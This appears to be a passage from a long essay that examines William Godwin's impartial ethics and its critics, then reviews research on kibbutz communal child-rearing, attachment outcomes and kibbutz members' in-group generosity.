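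Godwin later blamed his upbringing for this theory. At eleven he became the pupil of Samuel Newton, a Norwich minister who followed Robert Sandeman, an extreme Calvinist. Sandeman taught that God saves or damns people solely according to whether their understanding is correct. Godwin gave up the religion as an adult, but he later came to think that he had gone on believing that virtue required only correct judgment.

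The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin (1756–1836)* reports that Godwin counted only autonomous acts as moral. Rewards, punishments and the example of admired superiors can produce good conduct without conviction, so on this theory a teacher should offer reasons and leave the pupil to judge them. Godwin developed this approach in *The Enquirer* (1797), a book of essays that Clemit (1993) examines in *Godwin's Educational Theory*. He wanted children to study because they wished to, with a teacher who awakens that wish and then helps with difficulties. He objected to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Emile* (1762), in which a tutor secretly arranges what his pupil will discover, and called the system a "puppet-show exhibition". He wanted pupils to improve in ways that went beyond their lessons rather than become copies of their teachers.

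Suppose a boy will not share his apples. A Mohist official might praise the children who do share. Rousseau's tutor might arrange for the boy to go hungry one afternoon so that he learns what hunger is like. Godwin's teacher would ask him why his own hunger should matter more than his friend's, and would have to let him argue back.

A pupil taught to think independently may conclude, after a fair inquiry, that he ought to put his family first. This did not worry Godwin, because he thought the impartial standard was true and expected free discussion to lead people towards the truth. Anyone less sure of either point would have to choose between raising independent thinkers and raising impartial ones.

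By 1797, Godwin no longer relied on reasons alone. In *The Enquirer* he recommends imagining oneself in another person's place before deciding anything that affects them, and he wants children to read plays, poems and novels. Clemit connects this advice to a change in his ethics, since he now thought that moral judgments rest on feeling. The education he recommends in *The Enquirer* is therefore not quite designed to produce the people he described in 1793.

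### From fame to ridicule

*Political Justice* made Godwin famous. The essayist William Hazlitt remembered that no other work of the time had given "such a blow to the philosophical mind of the country". Wordsworth, Coleridge, Southey and other young writers admired it. When Godwin travelled through the Midlands in 1794, people everywhere knew who he was and received him kindly. The prime minister, William Pitt, thought the two volumes too expensive to reach many readers, which may be why the government did not prosecute Godwin.

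The attacks began in the middle of 1797. Godwin lists them in *Thoughts Occasioned by the Perusal of Dr. Parr's Spital Sermon* (1801), starting with two small pamphlets. Thomas Green, who wrote what Godwin believed was the earliest, rejected the impartial standard itself and denied that anyone could in practice derive right and wrong from the general good. Thomas Malthus published his *Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798. Robert Hall, a preacher at Cambridge, denounced the new philosophy in a sermon that Godwin thought lacked all decorum. In 1799 James Mackintosh, a friend of Godwin's, lectured against it at Lincoln's Inn in London. Samuel Parr, another friend, preached against universal benevolence before the Lord Mayor in April 1800. About ten hostile novels had also appeared by then. Godwin had made things worse in 1798 by publishing a frank memoir of his late wife, the feminist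 writer Mary Wollstonecraft, which revealed that her first child was illegitimate.

As Godwin recalled it, Mackintosh told his audience that if these philosophers ever came to power, they would be as ferocious and bloodthirsty as the worst of the French revolutionaries. This was unfair to Godwin, who had always opposed revolutions, but there is a serious argument in it. A man who believes he may sacrifice anyone, even his mother, for the general good has fewer scruples to stop him when he is wrong about what the general good requires. Godwin could have answered that his principle of private judgment forbids people to force their conclusions on others, but in his reply he mostly complained about Mackintosh's manners.

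Parr mainly attacked Godwin's dismissal of family feeling and gratitude. He seems to have argued that people act on these feelings, so a moralist who discredits them takes away motives that work and offers nothing as reliable in their place. Mencius had made a similar complaint about the Mohists. Parr added that universal philanthropy can hide insensibility "where other men feel". A man might, for instance, stay at home and write about the sufferings of nations when he ought to be visiting his sick sister. Parr also thought that the philanthropist's kind feelings could become so mixed with unkind ones that hardly anybody could separate them. Godwin chose many of his quotations from Parr to show how rude the sermon was, so they probably do not represent it at its best.

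Godwin replied that bad men can misuse any good principle, and that his own was too unpopular to help hypocrites much. That is a fair answer about deliberate hypocrisy, but it doesn't address the man who sincerely believes his pamphlet matters more than his sister.

Malthus argued instead that a benevolent society would not last, even if people could become benevolent. Godwin restates Malthus's calculation with England as the example. Suppose the land feeds eight million people, and farmers can add enough food for another eight million every twenty years. Suppose also that the population doubles every twenty years when nothing checks it, as it had in the North American colonies. After sixty years there would be 64 million people and food for 32 million. Malthus thought that only vice and misery could prevent this, as they do in existing societies. A society that abolished them would soon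 run short of food, and in Parr's summary its members would fall back into "the most corrupt and ferocious selfishness".

Godwin accepted Malthus's figures and praised him for an important discovery, but denied that only vice and misery could limit the population. If Malthus was right about the numbers, Godwin said, then a man who raises a large family has to some extent failed in his duty to the public. This is a good reply, because people who cared about everyone's good and knew what Malthus knew would have a reason to have fewer children. Malthus's conclusion therefore assumes that benevolence could reform everything in society except decisions about marriage and children, which he would have to defend separately. Godwin also remarked that exposing infants, as some ancient societies had done, compared well with vice and misery. He hoped that no modern country would need to do it, but reviewers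 seized on the remark.

### What Godwin changed, and when

In a summary added to the third edition of *Political Justice*, published at the end of 1797, Godwin wrote that feelings direct people's voluntary actions, while reason compares and regulates those feelings. In a private note in 1800, he listed three errors in the book. He had neglected the principle that morality rests only on pleasure and pain, overlooked that feeling, not judgment, is the source of human actions, and condemned the private affections without qualification. He traced all three errors to the Calvinism of his childhood and credited David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) with curing him of the last two.

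Godwin probably changed his mind mainly because he came to agree with Hume that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Reason can tell a man on a riverbank that a child is drowning and that he could reach her, but he will jump in only if he cares about something, such as the child, his reputation or his duty. If seeing the truth were enough to make people help one another, they could lose their attachments and still behave well. Once Godwin accepted that people need feelings in order to act, he could hardly go on attacking family affection as he had, because parental love is one of the strongest feelings a moralist has to work with.

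The dates count against two other explanations, that Godwin gave way to his critics and that falling in love with Wollstonecraft softened him. In the preface to his novel *St Leon*, published in December 1799, he wrote that he had wanted for more than four years to revise the early chapters of *Political Justice* on this point, which puts his doubts before December 1795. He renewed his acquaintance with Wollstonecraft in January 1796, and the attacks started more than a year after that. Godwin had an interest in showing that nobody had forced him to retreat, so his dating deserves some suspicion. But the second edition of *Political Justice*, already finished by December 1795, does tone down some of the rationalism.

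Wollstonecraft may still have influenced his new view. The *St Leon* preface quotes his memoir of her, where he says that attachments keep the mind active and alive. He adds that a man with a family has many small opportunities to give pleasure, and that affection may also make him "more prompt in the service of strangers and the public". Godwin never properly worked this into *Political Justice*. In the third edition, *Of Justice* still excludes gratitude from justice and virtue.

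### An impartial standard with partial motives

In his 1801 reply to Parr, Godwin relied on the distinction between standard and motive. His standard, which he called the criterion of virtue, was still the greatest general good. Motives, he wrote, are feelings, passions or habits. He had once thought that a good man and an ordinary man would usually do the same things for different reasons, but he now thought their reasons should usually be much the same too. In his view, a father should care for his child out of love, and this is right because he knows the child's needs, has more influence over the child than over anyone else, and can often help the child when he could do nothing for strangers.

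Godwin still wanted limits on affection. He described an ignorant parent who would let millions die to spare his child a moment's displeasure, and patriots who throw stones at foreigners in the street. He thought that, to avoid this, a virtuous person should recall the criterion as often as religious people say their prayers, spend part of every day being useful to strangers, and give some of his energy to distant countries and future generations.

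Returning to the example of the fire, Godwin said that few people would severely blame a man who saved his father without hesitating, even if Fénelon's life was worth more to the world, because the man acted from a feeling that usually does good. The habit of filial love also has value, so it might be better for people in general if he kept to it than if he broke it for one large benefit. Godwin added that a man would need passion to save Fénelon too, and that anyone who could do it from cold arithmetic would be a monster.

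Commentators disagree about how much Godwin gave up. Lamb argues that he kept a robust commitment to impartiality, and cites his statement that he must not let love for a parent or child interfere with an important public good. Lamb reports that Singer, Cannold and Kuhse, in *William Godwin and the Defence of Impartialist Ethics* (1995), see only a "muted impartialism" in the revised view. Lamb seems right that Godwin kept impartiality as his standard. But it no longer gives a definite answer in the Fénelon case, which Godwin had invented to illustrate it, because he did not say whether the benefit of saving Fénelon outweighs the value of the habit.

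The argument about habit needs a further step, because saving Fénelon once would not necessarily destroy a man's love for his family, let alone other people's love for theirs. Godwin could say instead that people cannot have this kind of love and also be ready to abandon their fathers in a fire. The choice would then be between two imaginary towns. In the first, sons love their fathers without reservation, do them countless small kindnesses, and once in a century let a Fénelon burn. In the second, sons always stop to calculate, so they save Fénelon but are colder at home. Someone who cared equally about everybody might well prefer to raise children in the first town, while admitting that the son who let Fénelon burn did the less useful thing. Brian Barry, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, suggests that Godwin moved in this direction, from judging single acts by their results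 to judging motives by the results they produce.

This defence of Godwin works only if something keeps affection within its limits. By his own later psychology, remembering the criterion cannot restrain a doting father unless he also has some feeling for the people his favouritism would hurt. Godwin saw this and wanted people to turn philanthropy itself into a passion. So he still needed an impartial motive strong enough to overrule parental love on the occasions that matter, even if it did not run daily life. In 1793 he had expected reason to supply that motive, but in 1801 he hoped that it would grow out of family affection, at least in a man with "a liberal and manly spirit". He offered no evidence that it does, and his own examples of the doting parent and the stone-throwing patriots suggest that it often doesn't.

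The standard is also hard to apply. Godwin regretted using an author in his example, because the benefits of a book seem too remote to move readers. He thought few would have hesitated if the man in the fire had been Napoleon Bonaparte, assuming that only he could save France from despotism and anarchy. In the same pamphlet, he called Bonaparte a beneficent genius and predicted that the French would be free. Three years later Bonaparte made himself emperor. A son who had relied on that forecast and saved Bonaparte instead of his father would have lost his father for nothing, a mistake he would have avoided by acting out of love.

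### Did politics turn readers against him?

Godwin thought his readers had left him because of politics. English supporters of the French Revolution had stood by it through the massacres of 1792 and the Terror of 1793 and 1794. They abandoned it in 1797, when nothing as terrible was happening in France but their cause was losing at home. He concluded that no new argument or event could explain the change, and that most supporters had followed fashion or their own interests.

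The timing partly supports Godwin. The case of Fénelon was in print from 1793 but became a scandal only in 1797, when it was no more shocking than before. But politics had also helped to make the book popular, as Godwin half admitted when he called it the child of the French Revolution, so its early success is no better evidence that he was right than the later attacks are that he was wrong. Malthus's argument, however, was new in 1798, and by 1800 Godwin agreed with Parr that he had been wrong about the affections. Politics can explain why so many people attacked him at once, and so rudely, even if some of their objections were correct.

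His explanation also creates a problem for his 1793 theory. He now wrote that temperament and social feeling produce people's opinions ninety-nine times in a hundred. If so, readers who had found his case for impartiality unanswerable dropped it when their friends did, without finding a flaw in it. He could have replied that they had never perceived the truth clearly, but then it would be hard to say what could count against the theory.

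Nobody grew up under the system of *Political Justice*. Godwin had advertised a school for twelve pupils at Epsom in 1783, ten years before the book, but too few enrolled and it never opened. He educated his daughter Mary and her half-sister Fanny at home, and encouraged the children to read widely and think critically. In 1814 Mary, aged sixteen, eloped with the poet Percy Shelley, who was married. Godwin refused to see the couple until they married, but kept taking Shelley's money. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that neither side seemed to live up to Godwin's standards of candour and disinterestedness. But Godwin had given up the original theory by then, and the family quarrel is little evidence of how any of them would have treated strangers.

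Godwin's admirers of the 1790s are a little more informative, though they were adults who had chosen to read him. That they later changed their minds suggests that people can quickly be argued into accepting an impartial standard, but may give it up once those around them do. It doesn't tell us whether children could acquire the motive, because Godwin's readers had been given only arguments.

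## Why did the kibbutzim stop raising children apart from their parents?

Unlike Godwin, the founders of the kibbutzim changed how children lived from the first weeks of life, and the arrangement lasted about seventy years. According to Balberg's *Here on Earth* (2024), kibbutz residents made up about 7.5% of Israel's Jewish population at their peak, around 1949, and about 2% in the 1980s and 1990s, when there were about 250 kibbutzim. By 1994, only 3 of about 260 kibbutzim still had children sleeping apart from their parents.

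### What the founders wanted

Many of the founders were young Jews from Eastern Europe, where wives depended on their husbands for money and parents had absolute authority over children. They wanted to end that kind of family. *"Children of the Dream" Revisited* (Aviezer, van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 1994) describes what the founders expected from raising children together. Women would be free to work as men's equals, and fathers would become affectionate instead of authoritarian. Children who grew up in a group would be loyal to it and less individualistic. They would also be safer, because the early kibbutzim were poor and remote. The children lived in the only brick building and never went hungry, while the adults lived in tents on rationed food.

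Kibbutz educators later drew another justification from psychoanalysis. They believed that conflict with parents damages children, and that a child with two emotional centres, the parents' home and the children's house, could have the parents' love and still get some protection from their failings. Some educators openly distrusted parents. *Discontent from Within*, a study of kibbutz upbringing, quotes one named Hazan, who feared in the late 1940s that the evening visit could "destroy everything that had been achieved during the day". But kibbutz parents, unlike Plato's guardians, always knew which children were theirs.

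The founders hoped to raise a new type of human being, without the faults they saw in their own upbringing. They mostly had in mind the virtues of a good kibbutz member, such as sharing and consideration for the group. Separate evidence is needed to tell whether children raised this way also cared about outsiders.

### Day and night in the children's house

Babies originally went to the infants' house straight from the hospital. Before the 1940s, two or three caregivers looked after 12 to 18 of them. Disease was the main danger, so the caregivers trained in hospitals, kept the house almost sterile, fed babies on a fixed schedule and restricted parents' visits.

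After the Second World War, the psychiatrist John Bowlby's work on children deprived of their mothers led educators to pay more attention to feelings. Kibbutzim gradually lengthened maternity leave from six weeks to three or four months and encouraged breastfeeding. From the early 1960s mothers visited their children every day in what members jokingly called the "love hour", and from the 1970s babies stayed at home until their mothers' leave ended. Infant groups shrank to between four and seven babies. By the 1990s there was one caregiver for every three toddlers and one for every four nursery-age children.

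Under communal sleeping, three or four children shared a bedroom, where each had a private corner to decorate. They ate, washed, played and learned in the same building. They spent the late afternoon and evening with their parents, who then took them back to the building and put them to bed. Nachshon Goltz, who grew up on a small kibbutz, recalls in The Jewish Independent's *From kibbutz to Perth* that he was with his parents for only three or four hours a day.

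At night, two watchwomen were responsible for every child in the kibbutz under twelve. They usually sat in the infants' house, listened to the other buildings through intercoms and made rounds. A different pair took over each week. The women were seldom complete strangers to the children, but a baby who woke might not know the woman who came very well, and she had little chance to learn what calmed that baby. Aviezer and colleagues cite a survey of 183 societies that found none in which infants regularly slept away from their parents.

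Aristotle's prediction that people would neglect children who belonged to everybody was wrong about daytime care in the kibbutzim, because particular caregivers were in charge of particular children and most did the job well. The night watch came closer to the neglect he predicted.

### How psychologists measure attachment

Attachment is the bond that an infant forms with a protective adult, usually by about its first birthday. In a 1994 talk, van IJzendoorn (*Attachment in context*) described it as an inborn capacity whose development depends on circumstances. The adult need not be a parent. Van IJzendoorn's example is from the *Iliad*, where Hector's small son is frightened by his father's helmet and clings to his nurse, then goes happily to Hector once the helmet is off.

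According to attachment theory, infants become securely attached to adults who respond sensitively to their signals, and insecurely attached to adults who reject them or respond inconsistently. Psychologists test this with the Strange Situation, a series of increasingly stressful episodes in which the mother twice leaves the infant for three minutes and comes back. They classify the infant mainly by how it behaves when she returns. A secure infant may be upset while she is away but calms down when she comes back. An avoidant infant does not go to her, while a resistant or ambivalent one seeks contact but also resists it, and may not settle. Researchers later added a disorganised category for infants who show no consistent way of coping. The test measures whether an infant can use a particular adult for comfort, not how much it loves that adult or how kind it will grow up to be.

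### Forty-eight infants

Sagi, van IJzendoorn and colleagues (1994), in *Sleeping Out of Home in a Kibbutz Communal Arrangement*, tested 48 infants aged 14 to 22 months. Of the 25 who slept at home, 20 (80%) were securely attached to their mothers, compared with 11 (48%) of the 23 who slept communally. When infants could also be classified as disorganised, the rates fell to 60% and 26%, a gap of about the same size.

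Nobody could assign infants to the two arrangements at random, so the researchers looked for other differences that might explain the result. The groups were similar in the mothers' age, education, job satisfaction and anxiety about separation, and in the infants' temperament and history of illness. Daytime care was equally good in both, and mothers and infants played together equally well. The only difference they found was that mothers whose infants slept at home had gone away more often and for longer, for example on short holidays. The researchers found no link between past separations and test results, which suggests that those infants did not stay calm in the test simply because they were used to separation.

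The parents in the communal group were probably not unusually indifferent to their children. Between eight months and two years after the study, all the communal kibbutzim in the sample voted to stop raising children apart from their parents. Many had waited mainly because they could not afford bigger homes.

The researchers blame the infants' insecure attachment on the contrast between day and night. The communal infants cried about ten times a week at night, and the mother who had comforted them in the afternoon never came. According to attachment theory, this kind of inconsistency produces resistant infants, and all the insecure infants in the communal group were resistant under the original scheme. But infants in an earlier kibbutz study were securely attached to their fathers at a normal rate (67%), although the fathers were just as absent at night. Perhaps infants elsewhere rely mainly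 on their mothers at night, so a father's absence makes less difference.

A sample of 48 is too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 6 to 58 percentage points. If the coders had classed two of the secure home sleepers as insecure, the result would have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Pairs of coders agreed on only 82% of infants, but they did not know where each infant slept, so their mistakes should not have favoured either group. The matching is weak evidence that the groups had similar backgrounds, because samples this small would reveal only large differences. Kibbutzim that had moved children home also tended to be more permissive and to give caregivers less influence.

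Other evidence supports this. In the earlier study, 59% of 85 communally sleeping infants were securely attached to their mothers, compared with 75% of 36 infants in city day care. Epstein used movement sensors to record the sleep of kibbutz children aged one to six, first in the children's house and again a year after they had moved home. They slept more efficiently at home, even though many of the homes were overcrowded. Their sleep might have improved anyway as they got a year older, but they had been sleeping worse than children raised in families and now slept about as well. Communal nights probably made some infants less secure, but nobody has measured the size of the effect well.

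### What remained in adults

The effects seem to have been much smaller by adulthood. Sidi and Aisenberg Shafran (2020), in *Effects of Kibbutz communal upbringing in adulthood*, surveyed 735 adults who had slept communally as children and 450 who had not grown up on a kibbutz. On five-point scales, the kibbutz group averaged 3.40 for comfort with closeness, compared with 3.53 for the others, and 3.75 for how well they thought they handled emotions, compared with 3.83. Upbringing accounted for about 1% of the variation in each score. The groups did not differ significantly in anxiety about relationships or avoidance of them.

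The gaps were wider among people with very low self-esteem or very high anxiety, and the researchers suggest that communal upbringing did lasting harm to a vulnerable minority. That may be true, but their method doesn't test it well. They found many participants through Facebook groups for people raised on kibbutzim, which may attract those with strong feelings about their childhood. And if communal upbringing lowered some people's self-esteem, kibbutz members with low self-esteem would not be comparable to outsiders with low self-esteem.

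Earlier studies also found little difference. *Ecology, childhood experiences, and adult attachment styles of women in the kibbutz* (Sharabany, Mayseless and colleagues, 2001) compared 152 mothers who had grown up on kibbutzim. Those who had slept communally as children described themselves as no less secure in their relationships than those who had slept at home. *Family and Communally Raised (Kibbutz) Children 20 Years Later* reports on 146 people whom psychologists studied in 1955 and again when they were about thirty. Those raised communally and those raised in their families were alike in education and in how they functioned as spouses, though there was some evidence that the communally raised found it harder to form intimate friendships. Lieblich's review, *A century of childhood, parenting, and family life in the kibbutz* (2010), concludes that objective studies show only negligible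 differences.

Some former kibbutz children remember their upbringing very differently. Shapira Berman, who was born on a kibbutz and now treats patients who grew up on one, recalls beautiful days but nights of "almost pure terror". A therapist's patients are not a random sample, but her account is consistent with the questionnaire results, because a child can be miserable every night for years and still score no differently from other people at fifty.

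Communal upbringing did make children's success in school depend less on their parents' education, a lasting effect that the founders would have welcomed. Ebenstein, Gould and colleagues (2019), in *The Nature versus Nurture Debate and the Direct Effect of Parental Influence*, used records of 36,369 kibbutz children born between 1974 and 1993. On average, growing up in a children's house made no difference to whether a child qualified for higher education, but it helped the children of less educated parents and held back those of more educated parents. Among children who spent their whole childhood in the houses, the link between their parents' schooling and their own success was about a third weaker than among those raised at home. The results of children raised in the houses also resembled those of their peers more closely, perhaps because they shared caregivers as well as a house.

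### When and why the children went home

A few kibbutzim had always let children sleep at home. Members elsewhere were voicing doubts about communal sleeping by the 1950s, and the movement to end it grew in the 1960s and 1970s. Ebenstein and colleagues collected data from 264 kibbutzim on when their children's houses closed. Nearly 80% of kibbutz children born in 1975 started life in a children's house, compared with about 25% of those born in 1985 and almost none by 1991. The founders had housed children together partly for safety, but in 1991 alone, 14% of kibbutzim closed their children's houses because parents feared that an Iraqi missile might hit one during the Gulf War.

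The war ended a practice that was already disappearing. One explanation for the longer decline is that richer kibbutzim could build homes with room for children. Lack of money clearly delayed the change in some places, but prosperity doesn't explain why parents wanted their children at home. The change also sped up in the 1980s, when many kibbutzim got into financial trouble and took on heavy debts to enlarge their homes. Ebenstein and colleagues found no relation between a kibbutz's wealth and when it closed its children's houses, but they used wealth in 2001, which may be a poor measure of what a kibbutz could afford in 1975.

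Another explanation is that members, especially younger ones, stopped believing in the ideology. *Economic Crisis and Disillusionment from Socialism* (Lavy, Ben-Porath and colleagues, 2025) shows that an economic crisis reduced support for left-wing parties on the kibbutzim. The crisis may therefore have weakened the commitment that kept some children's houses open. But it can't have started children's move back to their parents' homes, which was well under way in the 1970s, before the crisis.

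Psychological research probably mattered too. Bowlby's ideas and the early observers of kibbutz children influenced educators from the 1950s. The attachment studies came too late to have much effect, since the first large one appeared in 1985, when most kibbutz babies were already sleeping at home.

### Maternal instinct or bad jobs?

Women led the campaign to bring children home, and researchers have disagreed about why. In *Women in the Kibbutz* (1975), Lionel Tiger and Joseph Shepher argued that evolution had given women a stronger pull than men towards caring for their own infants, and that kibbutz women were following it. The anthropologist Melford Spiro, who had studied a kibbutz in the early 1950s, returned in the 1970s and came to a similar view in *Gender and Culture* (1979), that the women were expressing needs their culture had not created. In *Balancing the family and the collective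 in raising children*, Aviezer, Sagi and van IJzendoorn (2002) argue that communal sleeping was "predestined" to end because it betrayed the attachment needs of most parents and children.

The best evidence for these accounts is that women born on the kibbutz wanted the change. Unlike the founders, they had not chosen communal life, and they had grown up in children's houses among adults who believed in the system. If upbringing could make people content with communal child-rearing, it should have worked on these women. But they also remembered sleeping in the children's houses, and the mothers in Sharabany's study judged communal sleeping negatively. A woman who had lain awake there as a girl would not need an instinct to want something better for her daughter.

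The social explanation concerns the work available to women. Communal upbringing was supposed to free them from child care, but men never became caregivers, so women did the job for the whole kibbutz. It carried little prestige, and according to a 1969 survey, between a quarter and a third of caregivers left it each year. Aviezer and colleagues think that many women who were frustrated with their work turned to motherhood instead. If a woman preferred looking after her own baby to working a shift with six babies, that alone doesn't show whether she was following an instinct or choosing the better of two jobs.

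A theory about mothers also doesn't explain what fathers wanted. *The effect of children's sleeping arrangements (Communal vs. Familial) on fatherhood* studied 40 fathers on one kibbutz and found that men whose children slept at home were more involved with them and more satisfied with being fathers. Only seven of the 40 preferred communal sleeping, and all seven were over fifty. The study was small, but we would expect this split by age if the founders' convictions had faded.

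Inborn needs were presumably the same in 1925 as in 1985, so they can't by themselves explain why the practice ended when it did. The most plausible explanation combines inborn needs with changing circumstances. Many parents probably always wanted their children near them at night, but poverty, danger and conviction kept them from acting on that wish until those pressures weakened. Calling the end "predestined" is too strong, because the practice lasted for decades and researchers called it doomed only after it had ended.

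Neither side of the argument settles whether infants needed their parents at night or just someone familiar, such as a caregiver who slept in the same building every night. Sagi and colleagues' results can't show which, because the study compared infants who slept at home with infants watched by people who changed every week. If a familiar caregiver would have been enough, the way the kibbutzim organised the nights explains the infants' insecurity better than human nature does.

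Even if the biological account is right, it shows only that parents strongly want to be with their own children. This is a limited kind of partiality, since a mother could insist on having her son at home and still vote to share the kibbutz's income equally with families she hardly knew.

### Group care by day

Group care continued after communal sleeping ended. Infants who slept at home still spent about nine hours a day, six days a week, in the infants' house, starting at three or four months old. Even so, 80% of them were securely attached to their mothers. Aviezer and colleagues conclude that good group care need not interfere with close ties between parents and children. They stress the quality of the kibbutz care, which a 1993 overview rated the best in Israel, and do not extend the conclusion to poor day care.

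Parents therefore did not have to be their children's only source of security. In the earlier attachment study, 53% of the infants were securely attached to their caregivers, whether or not they were securely attached to their parents. When researchers followed up most of these children at age five, those who had been secure with their caregivers were more empathetic and independent in kindergarten. Security with their mothers or fathers did not predict either trait. But the kindergarten was another group setting run by caregivers, so the children may have behaved differently at home.

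## Did kibbutz upbringing make people care about outsiders?

Secure ties with a caregiver seem to have helped kibbutz children become more empathetic in kindergarten, but the other children there were from the same kibbutz. Very few researchers have looked at how people who grew up on a kibbutz treat outsiders. The best evidence is from a game that adult members played for money in 2000, but most of them had grown up elsewhere.

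### Comrades and country

The founders' plans give some idea of what to expect. Blasi, who spent almost a year on a kibbutz, writes in *The Kibbutz* (1977) that the founders wanted a new type of person who would accept the values of a just society. The norms he lists as the basis of kibbutz learning are less universal than that goal sounds. They are mostly about the community, such as work, economic cooperation and taking part in decisions, and only national service clearly reaches beyond it. Aviezer and colleagues describe the founders as socialists and Zionists who wanted national independence as well as equality. According to *Just How Cooperative are Kibbutz Members* (Ruffle and Sosis, 2002), the kibbutz was a way of settling Palestine with the eventual goal of founding a Jewish state.

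So the founders had two groups in mind, their fellow members and their nation. Ruffle and Sosis report that members served in combat units, volunteer youth groups and projects to settle new immigrants in numbers out of proportion to their small share of the population. A member who spent her evenings teaching Hebrew to a newly arrived family would be giving up her time for strangers, but those strangers had joined her own nation. She would also be doing what her neighbours expected, because kibbutz members saw leadership in national causes as their duty.

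The kibbutz founders wanted members to serve Israeli society, though this was not a plan for impartial benevolence. If the founders succeeded, members should at least have treated other Israelis unusually well.

### Children at play

Kibbutz children learned very early to think of themselves as a group. Aviezer and colleagues cite observations of two-year-olds who already talked about "we" and "ours" and defended each other in rivalries with other groups. They also describe a study of two groups of toddlers, about 20 months old on average, who often intervened in each other's quarrels. The toddlers seemed to have some idea of who was in the right, but who won depended more on alliances than on fairness. Toddlers in a city nursery might well behave the same way.

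At nursery age, kibbutz children competed less than city children and fought less over toys, but they were also more verbally aggressive and less emotionally involved with one another. In 1969 the psychologists Shapira and Madsen compared slightly older children in groups of four. Each child held a string tied to the same pen and could move it where they wanted only if the others let them. When the whole group earned the prizes, both kibbutz and city children cooperated. When each child could win prizes alone, the city children started pulling against each other, while the kibbutz children mostly kept cooperating. But the kibbutz children were playing with other kibbutz children, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have treated strangers.

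Kibbutz children may also have been better at seeing things from another person's point of view. *The performance of kibbutz- and city-reared Israeli children on two role-taking tasks* reports on 96 children in the first and fifth grades. Those from kibbutzim were better at fitting a message to the listener, for example by explaining something differently to a child than to an adult. Godwin recommended practising this kind of imagination, and impartial concern probably requires it, but so does persuading people for one's own gain. Ziv, Shulman and Schleifer's *Moral development* compared 610 kibbutz and city children in grades three to six and found no significant difference between the two groups in moral reasoning or in how guilty they felt after doing wrong.

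### A hundred shekels in an envelope

Ruffle, an economist, and Sosis, an anthropologist, tested adults with a game. Two players, each at home with an experimenter, share an envelope of 100 shekels, then worth about $25. Each privately decides how much to take. If the two claims add up to more than 100, both players get nothing. Otherwise each keeps what they claimed, and the experimenters increase the remainder by half and split it equally between them. If one player takes 20 and the other takes 60, the remaining 20 shekels become 30, so the players end up with 35 and 75. If both take 50, they get 50 each, and if neither takes anything, they get 75 each.

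Leaving one more shekel in the envelope therefore costs a player a quarter of a shekel and gives the partner three-quarters. A selfish player who was sure that the partner would take 40 would take 60. The less players take, the more they seem willing to give up for the partner's larger gain, although they might also take little for fear that the two players' total will exceed 100.

The members came from four kibbutzim that still shared all income equally. Each had between 500 and 700 members and was at least moderately successful economically. In one version of the game, 110 members played with an anonymous member of their own kibbutz. In the other, 61 members played with 61 residents of seven towns and cities. The experimenters told both players in these mixed pairs only that their partner lived elsewhere in Israel, to avoid evoking stereotypes about kibbutz members or particular towns.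 Since so few Israelis live on kibbutzim, most members probably assumed they were playing with someone from a town.

Members took an average of 29.6 shekels when playing with a fellow member and 35.2 when playing with an outsider. The city residents took 35.6. So members were more generous to their own kibbutz than to other Israelis, and treated other Israelis much as city residents did.

Fear of going over 100 doesn't explain the difference. Before learning the result, members guessed how much their partner would take. If this fear had made them take less with fellow members, they should have expected fellow members to take more than outsiders, but they expected them to take slightly less (40.4 shekels, compared with 41.3). Members tended to take about 0.6 shekels less for each shekel less they expected their partner to take. At that rate, the difference in expectations explains only about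 half a shekel of the gap. Ruffle and Sosis suggest that members may also have been protecting the cooperative atmosphere of the place where they would go on living.

The favouritism was small. By taking 5.6 shekels less, the average member gave up about 1.4 shekels, or 35 cents, and a fellow member gained about 4.2. This is weak evidence of what members would do for a stranger in serious trouble. But the decision was private and the other person was anonymous, so members had no one to impress, which makes it a better test of motive than service in a combat unit.

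The published version of *Cooperation and the in-group-out-group bias* (Ruffle and Sosis, 2006) calls members' cooperation with city residents "identical" to the residents' own. The averages are almost the same, but the samples were small. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from members taking about six shekels less than city residents to taking about five more. Members could therefore have been kinder to outsiders than city people were, by as much as they favored each other over outsiders, and this experiment might have missed it.

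The experiment also didn't have city residents play with people from their own street, which would have been a very useful comparison. If they too would have taken about 30 shekels from a neighbour, then kibbutz life made no difference to how people treat either neighbours or strangers. But if they would have taken 35 from anyone, then kibbutz members are more generous to their own group than city people are, and no less generous to everybody else. Members favoured their own kibbutz in either case, but we would have reason to attribute that to kibbutz life only in the second.

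### Born there or joined?

Of the 171 members who played, 131 were born outside the kibbutz. Kibbutz life may have made them cooperative (socialisation), or cooperative people may have chosen to join (self-selection). Ruffle and Sosis tried to separate the two by comparing members who had spent different fractions of their lives on the kibbutz. If kibbutz life makes people cooperative, members who have spent a larger fraction of their lives there should take less from the envelope.

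Among members playing with fellow members, someone who had lived on the kibbutz since birth took about ten shekels more than a new arrival of the same age. A simpler comparison between members born on the kibbutz and everybody else gave a gap of about six shekels, which was not quite statistically significant. In the 2002 draft, Ruffle and Sosis wrote that kibbutz socialisation "actually damages" members' willingness to cooperate with each other, and they repeated this in a 2003 draft of *Cooperation and the In-Group-Out-Group Bias*. In the published abstract, they dropped the claim and wrote that self-selection "largely accounts" for how cooperative members are.

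Ruffle and Sosis were right to drop the idea that growing up on a kibbutz made people less generous. To show this, they would have needed to know how the same people would have behaved if they had grown up in a city. Suppose that people who grow up in a city take 36 shekels on average, and that growing up on a kibbutz would reduce this to 32. Suppose also that the people who join as adults are idealists who would take 26 wherever they lived. Members born on the kibbutz would then take six shekels more than those who joined, even though their upbringing had made them take four fewer.

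Their later data also count against the claim. In *Does It Pay To Pray* (2003), Ruffle and Sosis had 558 members of 18 kibbutzim play the game with fellow members. Seven of the kibbutzim were religious, and they matched these with secular ones of similar size and wealth. Members who had spent more of their lives on a kibbutz took more, but only on the religious kibbutzim. The 342 secular members showed no significant effect, though they should have if communal upbringing in general made people less cooperative.

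Self-selection is a much better explanation. People who move to a kibbutz as adults give up a private income, and Stanford Magazine's *Farm Report* says that kibbutzim put applicants through long trial periods. People who were born there may stay because it is home. In the first experiment, they had relatives in 3.7 other households on average, compared with 2.1 for members born elsewhere. But newcomers might also have been eager to prove themselves, and Ruffle and Sosis point out that new members' enthusiasm for a group tends to fade as they get to know it. In that case, the newcomers' generosity would partly be an effect of having just joined, rather than of how generous they already were.

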